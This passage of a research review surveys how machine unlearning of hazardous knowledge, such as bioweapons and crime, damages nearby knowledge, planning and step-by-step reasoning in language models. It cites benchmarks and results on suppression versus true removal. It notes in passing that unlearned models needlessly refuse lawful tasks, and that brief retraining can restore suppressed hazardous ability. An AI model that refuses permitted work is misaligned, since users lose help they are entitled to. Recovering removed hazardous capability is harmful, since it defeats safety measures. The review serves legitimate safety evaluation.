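*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests noticing a problem separately from dealing with it, in a task close to survival reasoning. A model manages the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Suppliers fail, ports clog up and demand jumps, but the model sees only symptoms, such as longer waiting times. Each week it must write a diagnosis of the situation before it can place an order.

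Four leading models identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week, but their costs differed greatly. Deb and Krishnan scored the models on a scale where 0 matches a simple rule that ignores every symptom and 1 matches a statistical program with the same weekly information. The models scored between −0.23 and 0.62. The scale is a little unfair to them because the program also had the simulation's exact probabilities, while the models had only a description in words.

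None of these models had undergone unlearning for the test, so a gap between noticing a shortage and dealing with it can exist without unlearning. A tester therefore needs to measure the gap both before and after unlearning. The gap also does not always come from passivity. The two models that scored below zero ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, and they appear from their records to have overpaid for protection.

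*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports a similar gap in a simpler task, where a model chose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. The model identified the right option in its written reasoning 89% of the time, but often chose a different one.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes between plans that don't suit the task and plans that the agent abandons partway. Swapping plans between the original and unlearned models would help show which has happened. If the original model succeeds with the unlearned model's plans, the unlearned model can still plan but has trouble carrying plans out.

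Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, provide a way to measure dispositions. More ability never hurts, but an agent can have too much of a disposition as well as too little. They write the probability of success as

$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the agent's level of the disposition, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the ends of the range that suits the task. The function σ is the same as in the SimNPO loss, *a* sets how sharply success falls near the ends, and *A* rescales the result so its peak is 1.

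As an invented example, suppose surviving in the town requires readiness to take the initiative at a level between −1 and 3, and *a* is 1.65. A resident at level 1 always succeeds. If unlearning lowers its level to −2, the resident succeeds only 17% of the time, although its abilities haven't changed.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measure dispositions with tasks so easy that ability shouldn't affect the result. In the town, a tester could put a resident at home with little energy and enough credits to recharge, and see whether it does. If the resident correctly explains that it is about to die but writes a blog post instead of recharging, it has a problem with its disposition.

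### Whether a missing skill is gone or hidden

According to Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), passing a standard forgetting test does not show that a model has lost the information. Similarly, a model that fails a planning test may still have the skill.

To find out which tools can tell the difference, Kaleem built models with a known internal state by teaching two small models the birth cities of invented people and then making three versions of each. The first kept everything it had learned. The second, the retain-only version, never learned about 48 of the people. In the third, the suppressed version, unlearning could change only the upper layers, so the lower layers still encoded the birth cities of all 48.

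Questions about the cities couldn't separate the suppressed version from the retain-only one. If one picks a forgotten person at random for each model, the suppressed model had the higher score 51–58% of the time, where 50% means no difference. Two other tools did better:

- **Linear probes.** A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from the model's activations. With probes at the last layer, the figure rose to 81–89%.
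- **Brief retraining.** Kaleem retrained the models on half of the forgotten people and tested them on the other half. Measured by the improvement, the figure was 65–80%.

But the two tools gave conflicting results on real unlearning methods. After RMU, probes found no more trace of the cities in the Qwen model than in its retain-only counterpart, yet the RMU model relearned them much faster. A probe that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Both models were small and every fact was a single word, so the tools may work differently on plans.

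To test survival reasoning, researchers could train a probe to predict from the model's activations how many days a resident's energy will last. If the activations still encode this number, the model retains at least one piece of information needed for a good plan, though it may no longer use that information.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) provide a good template for the retraining test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model to answer questions about 100,000 invented people, then trained it on 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Retraining it at that point on half of the old questions brought accuracy on the other half back to nearly 100%. Retraining it at the end of the new training still brought accuracy back to 96%. The retraining data didn't include the answers to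 the other half, so the model must still have stored them.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain why a model can seem to forget so much so quickly. In their experiments, learning new facts first pushed the activations for all the old facts in the same direction. This shift hid the old facts but left the differences between them largely intact, and the model recovered some of the facts as training on the new ones continued. Changes specific to each fact built up more slowly and did lasting damage. Planning performance might also drop sharply early in unlearning and partly recover later, so testers should measure it at several points.

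Retraining a model on some plans can teach it to make others, whereas retraining it on some people's birth cities doesn't teach it where other people were born. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that tests often add information to a model and so can't show what it already knew. Quick recovery is evidence that a skill was suppressed only if a model that never had the skill learns it more slowly from the same examples. Almost every language model was trained on text that includes plans, so researchers would have to train a small one without them to make this comparison.

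Xu and colleagues retrain the model on no more examples than the forget set contained, drawn from the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text. In their simpler tests, one pass over the forget set usually brought accuracy on the retain set back to within three points of the original, so most of the collateral loss was suppression. If the unlearned concept were crime, retraining on the forget set would teach it to the model again. Retraining on recipes, travel plans and work schedules would be safer, but the tester would still need to check that the criminal ability hadn't also come back.

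### Predicting the damage in advance

All these tools require a model that has already unlearned something. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le) tried to predict the damage beforehand. The study sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B then unlearned each set separately, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

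The rise in perplexity was measured for each run at three distances from the target. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity grew on average by a factor of 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 on the other nine topics. Accuracy on a multiple-choice quiz fell in the same order but by much less, at 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points. Perplexity can therefore rise a lot while a model still answers most questions as well as before.

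The quantity they tried to predict is the damage to an evaluation set *e* relative to the forgetting of the forget set *f*:

$$\rho=\frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\mathrm{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\mathrm{before}})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\mathrm{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\mathrm{before}})}$$

PPL is perplexity. A value of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means perplexity rose as much on the evaluation set as on the forget set. The average increases above give about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for the others.

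The predictors used 80 measurements of each pair of sets, such as the length and variety of the texts and how similar the two sets were. The most predictive measurement was the distance between the sets' average embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The further apart the sets were, the less damage unlearning did. Unlearning tended to do more damage when the forget set contained long passages that resembled one another. Properties of the evaluation set alone were less predictive.

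Su, Shah and Le tested three kinds of predictor on topics the predictors had not been trained on. For each model and method, the best predictor explained 53–87% of the variation in damage when each of nine topics was left out in turn, and 58–89% on a tenth topic set aside from the start. These ranges overstate the accuracy a developer could expect, because they include only the best of the three predictors. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three predictors explained 75%, 50% and 26% of the variation on the tenth topic.

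Developers may care more about which forget sets are riskiest than about exactly how much damage each one causes. When each topic was left out in turn, the best rank correlations between predicted and actual damage ranged from 0.51 for the hardest case to 0.93. A separate comparison on Llama gives only 0.54 to 0.59 for the full set of measurements, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figures. In that comparison, using only the distance and similarity between the average embeddings worked about as well for UNDIAL but clearly worse for the other two methods.

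A predictor like this might well flag a forget set of heist stories as a risk to lawful plans, because the two are similar as text. But it was trained on encyclopedia passages, and nobody has tested it on planning. It also doesn't use gradients, which predicted unrequested forgetting better than activations did in the Enron experiment.

Activations can still help diagnose collateral loss. Before any unlearning, Wang and colleagues measured how much a concept's region of activations overlapped with those of neighbouring concepts. The unlearning method STEREO preserved 32% of the performance on the neighbours of "castle", where the overlap was 0.27, but under 2% on the neighbours of "dog", where the overlap was 0.89.

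### A test for crime and survival

A direct test could combine several of these tools. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The tester starts with three copies of a model. One is left unchanged, one unlearns crime, and one unlearns volcanoes. The last two forget to the same degree, and their weights change by the same total amount. Each copy then attempts 1,000 lawful tasks in a town like *Emergence World*. In every task a resource is running out, and getting more takes five to ten steps that depend on one another. Scripted neighbours behave the same way each time, so a copy can't fail just because its neighbours do nothing.

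The original model completes 700 tasks, the model that unlearned volcanoes completes 640, and the model that unlearned crime completes 520. Unlearning crime therefore lowered the planning score by 18 points, which the tester divides as follows.

| Part of the loss | Points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General cost of unlearning | 6 | The model that unlearned volcanoes loses them too |
| Needless refusals | 5 | The model declines 50 more lawful tasks than the control does, and completes them after rewording |
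| Not yet explained | 7 | Neither check accounts for them |

Rewording matters because a refusal could hide a lost skill. Any task the model still failed after rewording would belong in the last row.

A 7-point gap between two models' scores is unlikely to be luck if the test has 1,000 tasks, because chance would typically shift the gap by only about 2 points. With 100 tasks, chance alone would typically shift it by about 7 points.

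The subtraction assumes that the separate effects add up, which they may not. Repeating the test at several strengths would help check this. The unexplained points may also have causes other than shared representations. *I-CARE* (2026), a study of unlearning in image generators, points out that biased training data or badly chosen settings can damage related concepts. The tester should therefore repeat the experiment with other crime texts and another unlearning method.

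A second control would show whether the planning loss comes from unlearning crime in particular. Another copy of the model could unlearn mountain expeditions, using stories with as much planning as the crime stories. If its planning declines as much as that of the copy that unlearned crime, the cause is training against plans of any kind, and a forget set with fewer complete plans might do less damage.

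To explain the remaining 7 points, the tester would first have the original model carry out the unlearned model's plans. Tasks that now succeed suggest that the unlearned model's disposition changed or that it has trouble carrying out plans. For tasks that still fail, the tester would briefly retrain the unlearned model on recipes and travel plans, and train the original model on the same examples to measure how much the training helps by itself. If the unlearned model catches up after a few dozen examples, the skill was probably suppressed. If it improves no faster than a small model that was never trained on plans, the skill is probably gone.

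## Losses in knowledge close to the forgotten concept

Most measurements of collateral loss cover factual knowledge rather than planning. They still help show how far damage spreads from a forgotten concept, and whether a model can lose its harmful uses while keeping the harmless ones.

### Questions at growing distances from a bioweapon

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) measures how the loss of knowledge changes with distance from the forgotten concept. It starts with the 1,273 questions on hazardous biology in WMDP. A language model named the topic of each question, such as anthrax, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, a search program ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles, and an article's rank served as its distance. The language model then listed the main facts in each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. This produced 352,961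 questions on 70,706 topics.

The ten articles nearest to influenza B include those on influenza A and the 2009 pandemic virus. Avian influenza and viral pneumonia are within the first 50, and rhinoviruses, which cause most colds, are within the first 100. Herd immunity and DNA sequencing rank between 250 and 500. Beyond 500, the articles have nothing to do with influenza and include lists of films.

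Let θ stand for the original weights and θ′ for the weights after unlearning, and let $U(\theta,c)$ be the share of questions about topic *c* that the original model answers correctly. The ripple effect at distance *x* from a target $c_0$ is the average loss over all topics at that distance:

$$\mathcal{R}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c\,:\,d(c_0,c)=x}\big[U(\theta,c)-U(\theta',c)\big]$$

Ranks are a rough measure of distance. Wikipedia has so many articles about influenza that the 400th nearest may still be closely related, while for a subject with few articles the 50th may already be off topic. Words with two meanings can also distort the ranking. The nearest article to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album of the same name. Rinberg and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge which of two topics was closer to a third. The workers agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time when one topic was among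 the ten nearest and the other was far away, but no more often than chance when both were far away. Broad bands of distance are therefore more informative than single ranks.

An article can also be far from one target and close to another. Each question appears at nearly eight distances on average, and an article that ranks 600th for anthrax may rank 20th for another target, smallpox. Some of the loss measured at large distances may therefore come from articles that are close to a different target.

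### How far the damage spreads

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). For each, the table gives Che and colleagues' own scores for the saved version that best balanced forgetting and usefulness. Random guessing would score about 25% on either set of multiple-choice questions. MT-Bench grades open-ended conversation from 1 to 10.

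| Method | What it does | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No unlearning | 70% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | Gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set | 25% | 52% | 1.3 |
| TAR | Trains the model to resist attempts to restore the knowledge | 28% | 54% | 1.2 |
| RMU | Moves activations towards a random vector | 26% | 59% | 6.8 |
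| RMU with adversarial training | Also disturbs the activations during training | 32% | 60% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations on harmful text resemble noise | 29% | 59% | 7.1 |
| ELM | Imitates a novice | 24% | 59% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | Moves activations on harmful text to unrelated directions | 26% | 61% | 7.6 |
| PB&J | Projects out directions associated with the target | 31% | 63% | 7.8 |

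On the *RippleBench* questions, the original model's accuracy stayed high at every distance from the forgotten concept. All eight unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the nearest topics. Gradient difference and TAR lowered it by more than 25% relative to the original, while rerouting, PB&J and RMU with adversarial training caused smaller drops.

Accuracy generally recovered with distance from the forgotten concept, but some loss remained past distance 50. A model that had unlearned bioweapons could therefore also be a little less accurate on questions about the common cold. ELM's accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. Rerouting and PB&J came close to the original model's accuracy on distant topics, whereas gradient difference and TAR stayed well below it at every distance.

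The losses from gradient difference and TAR are weak evidence about shared knowledge. Che and colleagues found that models trained with these methods often struggled with basic fluency, and their MT-Bench scores are barely above the minimum. A model in that state will also do badly on lists of films. The losses from ELM and rerouting are better evidence of specific damage, because those models still converse almost as well as the original and lose more on virology than on distant subjects.

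Accuracy also depended on the length of training. Che and colleagues had saved each model at eight points during unlearning. RMU's accuracy kept falling from one point to the next, while ELM's fell early and then partly recovered. The saved models that forgot more near the target also tended to lose more at distances of 50 and 500. An earlier, anonymous version of *RippleBench*, with about a seventh as many questions, found the same trade-off and no method clearly ahead of the others.

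The shape of the curve seems to depend little on the model. When Rinberg and colleagues repeated the ELM test on Mistral, Zephyr and a 34-billion-parameter Yi model, the curves were nearly identical to Llama's.

### Forgotten questions with familiar neighbours

The unlearned models scored about the same as chance on the original WMDP questions, but most did much better on questions about the nearest Wikipedia topics. The earlier version of *RippleBench* found a large gap even between the original questions and new ones about the same topics. It concluded that forgetting depended more on whether a topic came from WMDP than on how distant it was.

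Rinberg and colleagues suggest two causes for these losses. The unlearning methods may suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concept largely intact, and words with several meanings may bring in neighbours that are not really related. They also checked whether the questions got worse with distance from the forgotten concept, and found no sign of this in crowd workers' answers.

Part of the gap may come from an uneven answer key. In the generated questions, the correct answer is C 44.1% of the time and B 37.6% of the time. A model that knew nothing and always chose C would get 44% right, compared with 25% if the answers were evenly spread. Rinberg and colleagues point out that this bias doesn't affect a comparison of the same questions before and after unlearning. But the gap is between two different sets of questions, so the bias could affect it.

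If the gap is mostly real, a model could fail every test question about burglary and still know nearly everything a burglar needs. Unlearning would then do little damage to planning, but it would also do little to stop the model from helping burglars. However, *From Theft to Bomb-Making* reports that unlearning one kind of harmful knowledge can also remove harmful knowledge that wasn't in the forget set.

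### Open-ended answers

Multiple-choice questions can miss some losses, so Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, asked for written answers. They used keywords from harmful texts to write harmless questions. For example, instructions for mixing an explosive could lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. They removed questions that the forget set could help to answer, and another language model graded the responses from 1 to 10.

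Three of the four methods tested were used to unlearn just 50 harmful responses about subjects such as drugs and weapons. Gradient ascent with a retain term lowered the average grade from 7.26 to 2.26, and three quarters of the answers got the lowest grade. NPO lowered it to 3.66. RMU, which was used to unlearn hazardous biology in a different model, lowered the grade from 7.85 to 4.50. Yet MMLU scores fell by only about two points after gradient ascent, by one after RMU and not at all after NPO.

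These results are much worse than the multiple-choice tests would suggest, but not all of the loss is specific to nearby knowledge. Scores on MT-Bench, which also requires written answers, fell from 6.70 to 5.49 after gradient ascent and to 6.04 after NPO, so those models became worse at writing answers in general. For RMU the score fell only from 7.26 to 6.96, so RMU's loss on nearby questions is the clearest sign of specific damage. For example, the RMU model failed on a question about how virology relates to other sciences.

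Ko and colleagues also trained a separate model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned models could no longer answer. After RMU, the answers to 98.7% of the questions it found got the lowest grade. This figure doesn't measure how common such failures are, because the search kept only questions that had already produced failures. The search does show that failures extend beyond the topics most obviously related to the forgotten concept.

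Repairing the damage was difficult. Ko and colleagues retrained a model on the questions it had failed. This brought its grade on nearby questions back to 7.49, but 10% of its responses to harmful prompts became harmful again. A second way of retraining made 90% of them harmful. They then added failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. Over three rounds, the grade on nearby questions went from 3.45 to 6.15, then 2.45, then 4.66, and each round left new questions that the model couldn't answer.

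### Harmful and harmless uses of the same concept

Rhinoviruses are a harmless subject close to a dangerous one, but thefts and honest errands overlap much more closely. The 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless uses in *ConceptGuard* are more like the thefts and errands.

The harmful half of the data consists of answers that GPT-3.5 gave to dangerous prompts. GPT-5 labelled the concept behind each answer, and the researchers left out concepts that are dangerous in any use, such as bioterrorism. For each remaining answer, GPT-5 then wrote a harmless question about the same concept and an answer of similar length and structure. In one pair, the harmful request is for a script that steals users' data, and the harmless question is how to protect such data. The pairs are spread unevenly across 68 concepts, with 302 on cybersecurity, 219 on social engineering (manipulating people into giving up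 information or access), and 103 on disinformation.

The researchers first fine-tuned four models on both halves, so that each model learned both uses of every concept. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5. Each then unlearned the harmful half by gradient ascent, SimNPO, RMU or UNDIAL, with the harmless half as the retain set. A language model graded the answers to harmful questions for harmfulness and the answers to harmless questions for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The contextual separation score for a concept *c* is the difference between the averages:

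$$\mathrm{Sep}(c)=\mathrm{Help}(c)-\mathrm{Harm}(c)$$

A perfect model would score 1. A model that helps with everything scores about 0, and so does one that produces only gibberish. The overall score weights each concept by its number of questions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before any of this training | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
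| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Retain-only model | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent made Llama as harmless as the base model but less helpful. Unlearning removed everything the model had gained from the harmless half and some of what it could already do, so the developer would have been better off with the base model. The same happened in all three Qwen models, where the damage was much greater. In the smallest, helpfulness fell to 0.08, compared with 0.33 in the base model. Helpfulness fell even though the method kept training the model on the harmless half.

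RMU had the highest separation of the four unlearning methods on three of the models. In the Qwen family, its separation score rose with model size, from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53. But larger base models also score higher, so RMU's gain over the base model rose only from 0.04 to 0.15.

### What the retain-only model implies

The retain-only Llama, which started from the same base model and was trained only on the harmless half, separated harmful from harmless uses twice as well as RMU. It was also more helpful than the model fine-tuned on both halves, so learning the harmful uses had not helped with the harmless ones. The smallest Qwen model showed a similar gap, with separation of 0.56 for the retain-only version and 0.26 for RMU.

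This implies that training can produce a model that handles the harmless uses well but not the harmful ones. The low scores after unlearning are therefore a failure of the methods and don't prove that the two uses are inseparable. If the same holds for crime, a model could in principle lose the ability to plan a theft and still plan a lawful search for food as well as before.

But the retain-only model had an easier task because it had nothing to unlearn. An unlearning method has to undo training that has already changed the weights for both uses. The base model had also been trained on a great deal of web text before the experiment, presumably including descriptions of fraud and hacking. The retain-only model's low harmfulness may partly reflect a tendency to refuse. The result therefore shows that a model can behave well on both kinds of question, but not that it has lost the ability to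 do harm.

Safety fine-tuning raises the same doubt. The researchers trained the base model on the harmless half and on refusals to every harmful prompt. The resulting model's separation, 0.43, was higher than any unlearning method's because it gave fewer harmful answers. It was slightly less helpful than RMU and SimNPO, probably because it refused some harmless questions. The comparison favours safety fine-tuning because the model had been trained to refuse prompts much like those in the test. Training a model to refuse may also suppress the harmful ability without removing it.

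### Which concepts separate well

The choice of method changed how well a model separated the two uses overall, but had much less effect on which concepts it separated best. In the smallest Qwen model, anonymity and social media were among the best three concepts for all four methods, and robotics and surveillance were among the worst three. In Llama, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications were the best three for all four methods. Automation was among the worst in Llama, although it was among the best in the smallest Qwen model for three of the methods.

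A developer therefore can't assume that a concept that separates cleanly in one model will also do so in another. ELM's curve in *RippleBench* hardly changed between models, but it averages over thousands of topics, so it can stay the same even when the losses on particular topics differ between models.

Two of these concepts, surveillance and social engineering, are close to the planning steps in a theft. Results for surveillance, which resembles watching a building, were poor for every method in the small Qwen model and for RMU and SimNPO in Llama. Results for social engineering were good in Llama, which might seem to suggest that a model can lose the ability to manipulate people but still understand them.

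*ConceptGuard* offers limited evidence on whether unlearning damages planning and survival reasoning, because its harmless examples lean towards defence and education. A typical harmless question about social engineering would be how to recognise it, and a model can explain how to spot a swindler without being able to win over a sceptical neighbour. Few of the pairs match a harmful act with a lawful way to reach the same goal, such as stealing food and getting it honestly.

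The results have other limitations. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a method may have separated the two by writing style. The researchers derived the test questions from the training answers, so the scores partly measure memory. They used the same untuned settings for all the models, and tuning might have narrowed the gap to the retain-only model. They did try shrinking the forget set, but this raised separation only slightly. Finally, the models only wrote answers and never had to act on them.

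### Forgotten and retained material in one question

Separate scores for harmful and harmless questions also miss cases where one question involves both. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether Botox is suitable for migraines. Botox is a medical treatment, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is a potential bioweapon, so it isn't obvious how a model that has unlearned bioweapons should answer.

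Hu and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem by putting two questions in the same prompt, one about the unlearned topic and one about knowledge the model was meant to keep. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the second kind of question reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. In a Llama model that had unlearned Harry Potter by gradient ascent, 31% of the original answer reappeared when a question about another book stood alone, and 14% when it followed a question about Harry Potter. Across five methods, combining the questions cut the score by a factor of 2 to 2.5 for Harry Potter and by a factor of 3 to 6 for hazardous knowledge.

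Unlearning probably didn't cause all of this drop. Hu and colleagues give no score for the original model on the combined prompts, and that model also changes its answers when given two questions together. In their example, it states Euler's theorem one way when asked about it alone and quite differently after a question about norovirus. The unlearned model, however, gave a recognisable version of the theorem when asked about it alone, but only a string of symbols that stated no theorem after the norovirus question.

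In a second, better-controlled test, Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with a term from the forget set. For instance, a question about abstract algebra had "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme, as an option. If anything, this should make the questions easier. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% with RMU but changed by less than two points with four other methods.

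RMU scrambles activations on text like the forget set, so a single word may be enough to disturb how the model reads everything around it. This could be a serious problem for an agent such as a resident of the simulated town, which chooses from a list of possible actions that includes stealing. If the resident had unlearned theft by RMU, seeing that option might disrupt its thinking about every other action, including going home to recharge. The resident could seem to have lost its ability to plan, yet plan perfectly well once stealing was removed from the list.

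The hardest questions in *BLUR* can't be split into two parts. Hu and colleagues wrote 50 that compare Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how a magical object from each reflects the corrupting influence of power. They asked models that had unlearned only Harry Potter, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 on what they got right about *The Lord of the Rings*. More than 80% scored below 3, and one model just repeated the question. A shopkeeper's question about how to arrange stock so that thieves can't reach it is similar, because a good answer needs both some idea of what thieves do and ordinary knowledge of running a shop.

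### Tasks that share only a form

Two texts can also be close because they share a structure, even if their subjects are unrelated. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. The forget set contained 6,128 harmful questions about images, with answers, and the retain set contained the same number of ordinary science questions.

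You et al. extracted patterns from the harmful answers, such as giving a solution step by step or the phrase "fill A with B". They wrote tasks on harmless subjects that required the same patterns, and removed any that the forget set could help answer. After unlearning with RMU, the quality of the model's responses on these tasks fell by more than 79%, while its scores on standard tests of image understanding fell only modestly.

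This bears more directly on planning than any of the losses in biology, because a burglary and a shopping trip share this kind of pattern. But the quality score combines fluency, relevance and correctness, so the model may have lost the ability to put steps in order, or its writing may have broken down as soon as an answer began to look like one from the forget set. You et al. also found that the damage was avoidable. Their method for protecting such patterns kept more than 98% of the original quality, and the model still gave no harmful answers on the safety test.

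## Losses in step-by-step reasoning

Many current models work through a problem in writing before answering. Researchers can read this text to check whether unlearning has damaged the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Why unlearning has to act on the steps

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, writes a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before its final answer. Special markers show where the trace begins and ends. Later steps and the answer depend on the earlier steps. A resident of the simulated town might write that it has 30 units of energy left, that it loses about 10 a day, and that it should recharge within two days. If it underestimates the daily loss, it may recharge too late.

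Unlearning only the answer leaves the forgotten material in the reasoning trace, where users can read it and where it can lead the model back to the forgotten answer. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) introduces a benchmark to measure this. It has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and every question comes with a trace and an answer. To make the traces realistic, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 answer similar questions about real authors, then had GPT-4o adapt that reasoning to the invented ones.

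When Yoon and colleagues trained models to forget only the answers, much of the material the models were meant to forget stayed in their reasoning traces. Gradient ascent on the traces alone worked better, because the model could no longer build the steps that led to the answer. They also found that a model that seemed to have forgotten a fact could still reveal it when made to skip or shorten its thinking.

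Applying unlearning to reasoning traces is risky if the target is crime, because a trace about a burglary would consist mostly of planning steps that lawful plans also need.

### R2MU

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, tested unlearning on two reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first removed hazardous biology with RMU, which pushes activations on the forget set towards a random vector. In the smaller model, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, close to guessing. But a language model used as a judge still classed 19.7% of the reasoning traces as containing useful information. In one case, the trace supported the correct option, C, but the model answered A.

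Two simple fixes barely helped. Starting each response with an empty trace left 18.9% of traces leaking, and penalising words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a new line of thought, left 19.6%.

Their own method, R2MU, adds two terms to RMU's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{unthink}}+\nu\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoT}}$$

To compute $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{unthink}}$, the software splits each forget text into segments and has the model write a reasoning trace after each one. Training then pushes the activations on those traces towards the random target. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoT}}$ keeps the activations on worked mathematics solutions close to their original values. The weights μ and ν set the strength of the two terms.

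The reasoning score in the table is the average score on three tests: AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which contain difficult math problems, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Traces that leak | Hazardous biology | Reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| 8B, RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| 8B, R2MU without the mathematics term | 1.0% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
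| 8B, R2MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| 14B, original | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| 14B, RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| 14B, R2MU without the mathematics term | 0.8% | 31.0% | 16.9% | 68.2% |
| 14B, R2MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

Without the mathematics term, the smaller model solved no problems on any of the three tests. This failure was not visible in its MMLU score, which was within a point of the full method's. Both versions had encyclopedia text in the retain set, but only the worked solutions protected reasoning. They did so even on the science questions, where the full method scored 40.4%, compared with the original model's 38.9%. This is some support for adding lawful plans to the retain set.

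How well the protection works depends on its strength, ν. The smaller model solved 40.0% of the MATH-500 problems with ν at 0.25 and 84.2% with ν at 1.

Wang and colleagues also used R2MU to unlearn responses to harmful requests, which resembles unlearning crime more than removing facts about viruses does. On three safety tests, the average share of safe responses rose from 51.7% to 84.0% in the smaller model and from 60.1% to 85.8% in the larger one. RMU reached only 63.6% and 69.8%. Average reasoning scores after R2MU stayed within about a point of the original models' scores.

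The reasoning tests were unrelated to the forgotten material, although these results look excellent. On the biology questions, R2MU's traces were gibberish, with phrases such as "Wait, no, no, what is it?" The judge's instructions put repetition and irrelevant text in the only category that counted as successful forgetting. The leakage score therefore can't distinguish a model that reasons sensibly without the hazardous facts from one that can't reason about the question at all.

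### A conflicting result in models that read images

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found much more damage. They used two seven-billion-parameter models that take images and text, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL. The data were profiles of people, with pictures, questions and written reasoning. The models had to forget some people and remember the others.

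They introduced a measure called reasoning capability retention (RCR). A judge model reads each trace three times and decides each time whether the reasoning is valid and supported by the evidence. If $v_{ij}$ is 1 when the judge approves trace *i* on reading *j*, and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathrm{RCR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{3}v_{ij}\ge 2\Big]$$

where *N* is the number of traces and the symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. RCR is therefore the share of traces that the judge approves at least twice.

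In Qwen, every method that changed the model's weights lowered RCR on all four parts of the data, including those covering the people the model was meant to remember and a separate set of celebrities. R2MU did severe damage, and its reasoning traces often repeated "wait" or "thinking" without making progress. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the remembered people reflected little of this damage, falling only from 54.1% to 52.8%.

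R2MU also caused very little forgetting here. Accuracy on the people the models were supposed to forget fell only from 60.7% to 57.0%. R2MU may simply have been a poor fit for these models, since it damaged reasoning this much and still failed to make them forget.

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Text models that DeepSeek had trained to reason | Image-and-text models fine-tuned on the benchmark |
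| Forgotten material | Hazardous biology or harmful responses | Profiles of particular people |
| Protection for reasoning | Worked mathematics solutions | None mentioned |
| Reasoning tests | Mathematics and science exams | Questions much like those in the forget set |
| Measure | Correct final answers | Valid steps, according to a judge |

The protection for reasoning could explain most of the disagreement, because R2MU also destroyed reasoning in the text models when it lacked the mathematics term. Li and colleagues describe extending the attack on traces to image reasoning but don't mention the mathematics solutions. They may still have included those solutions, since they say they followed the recommended settings for each method.

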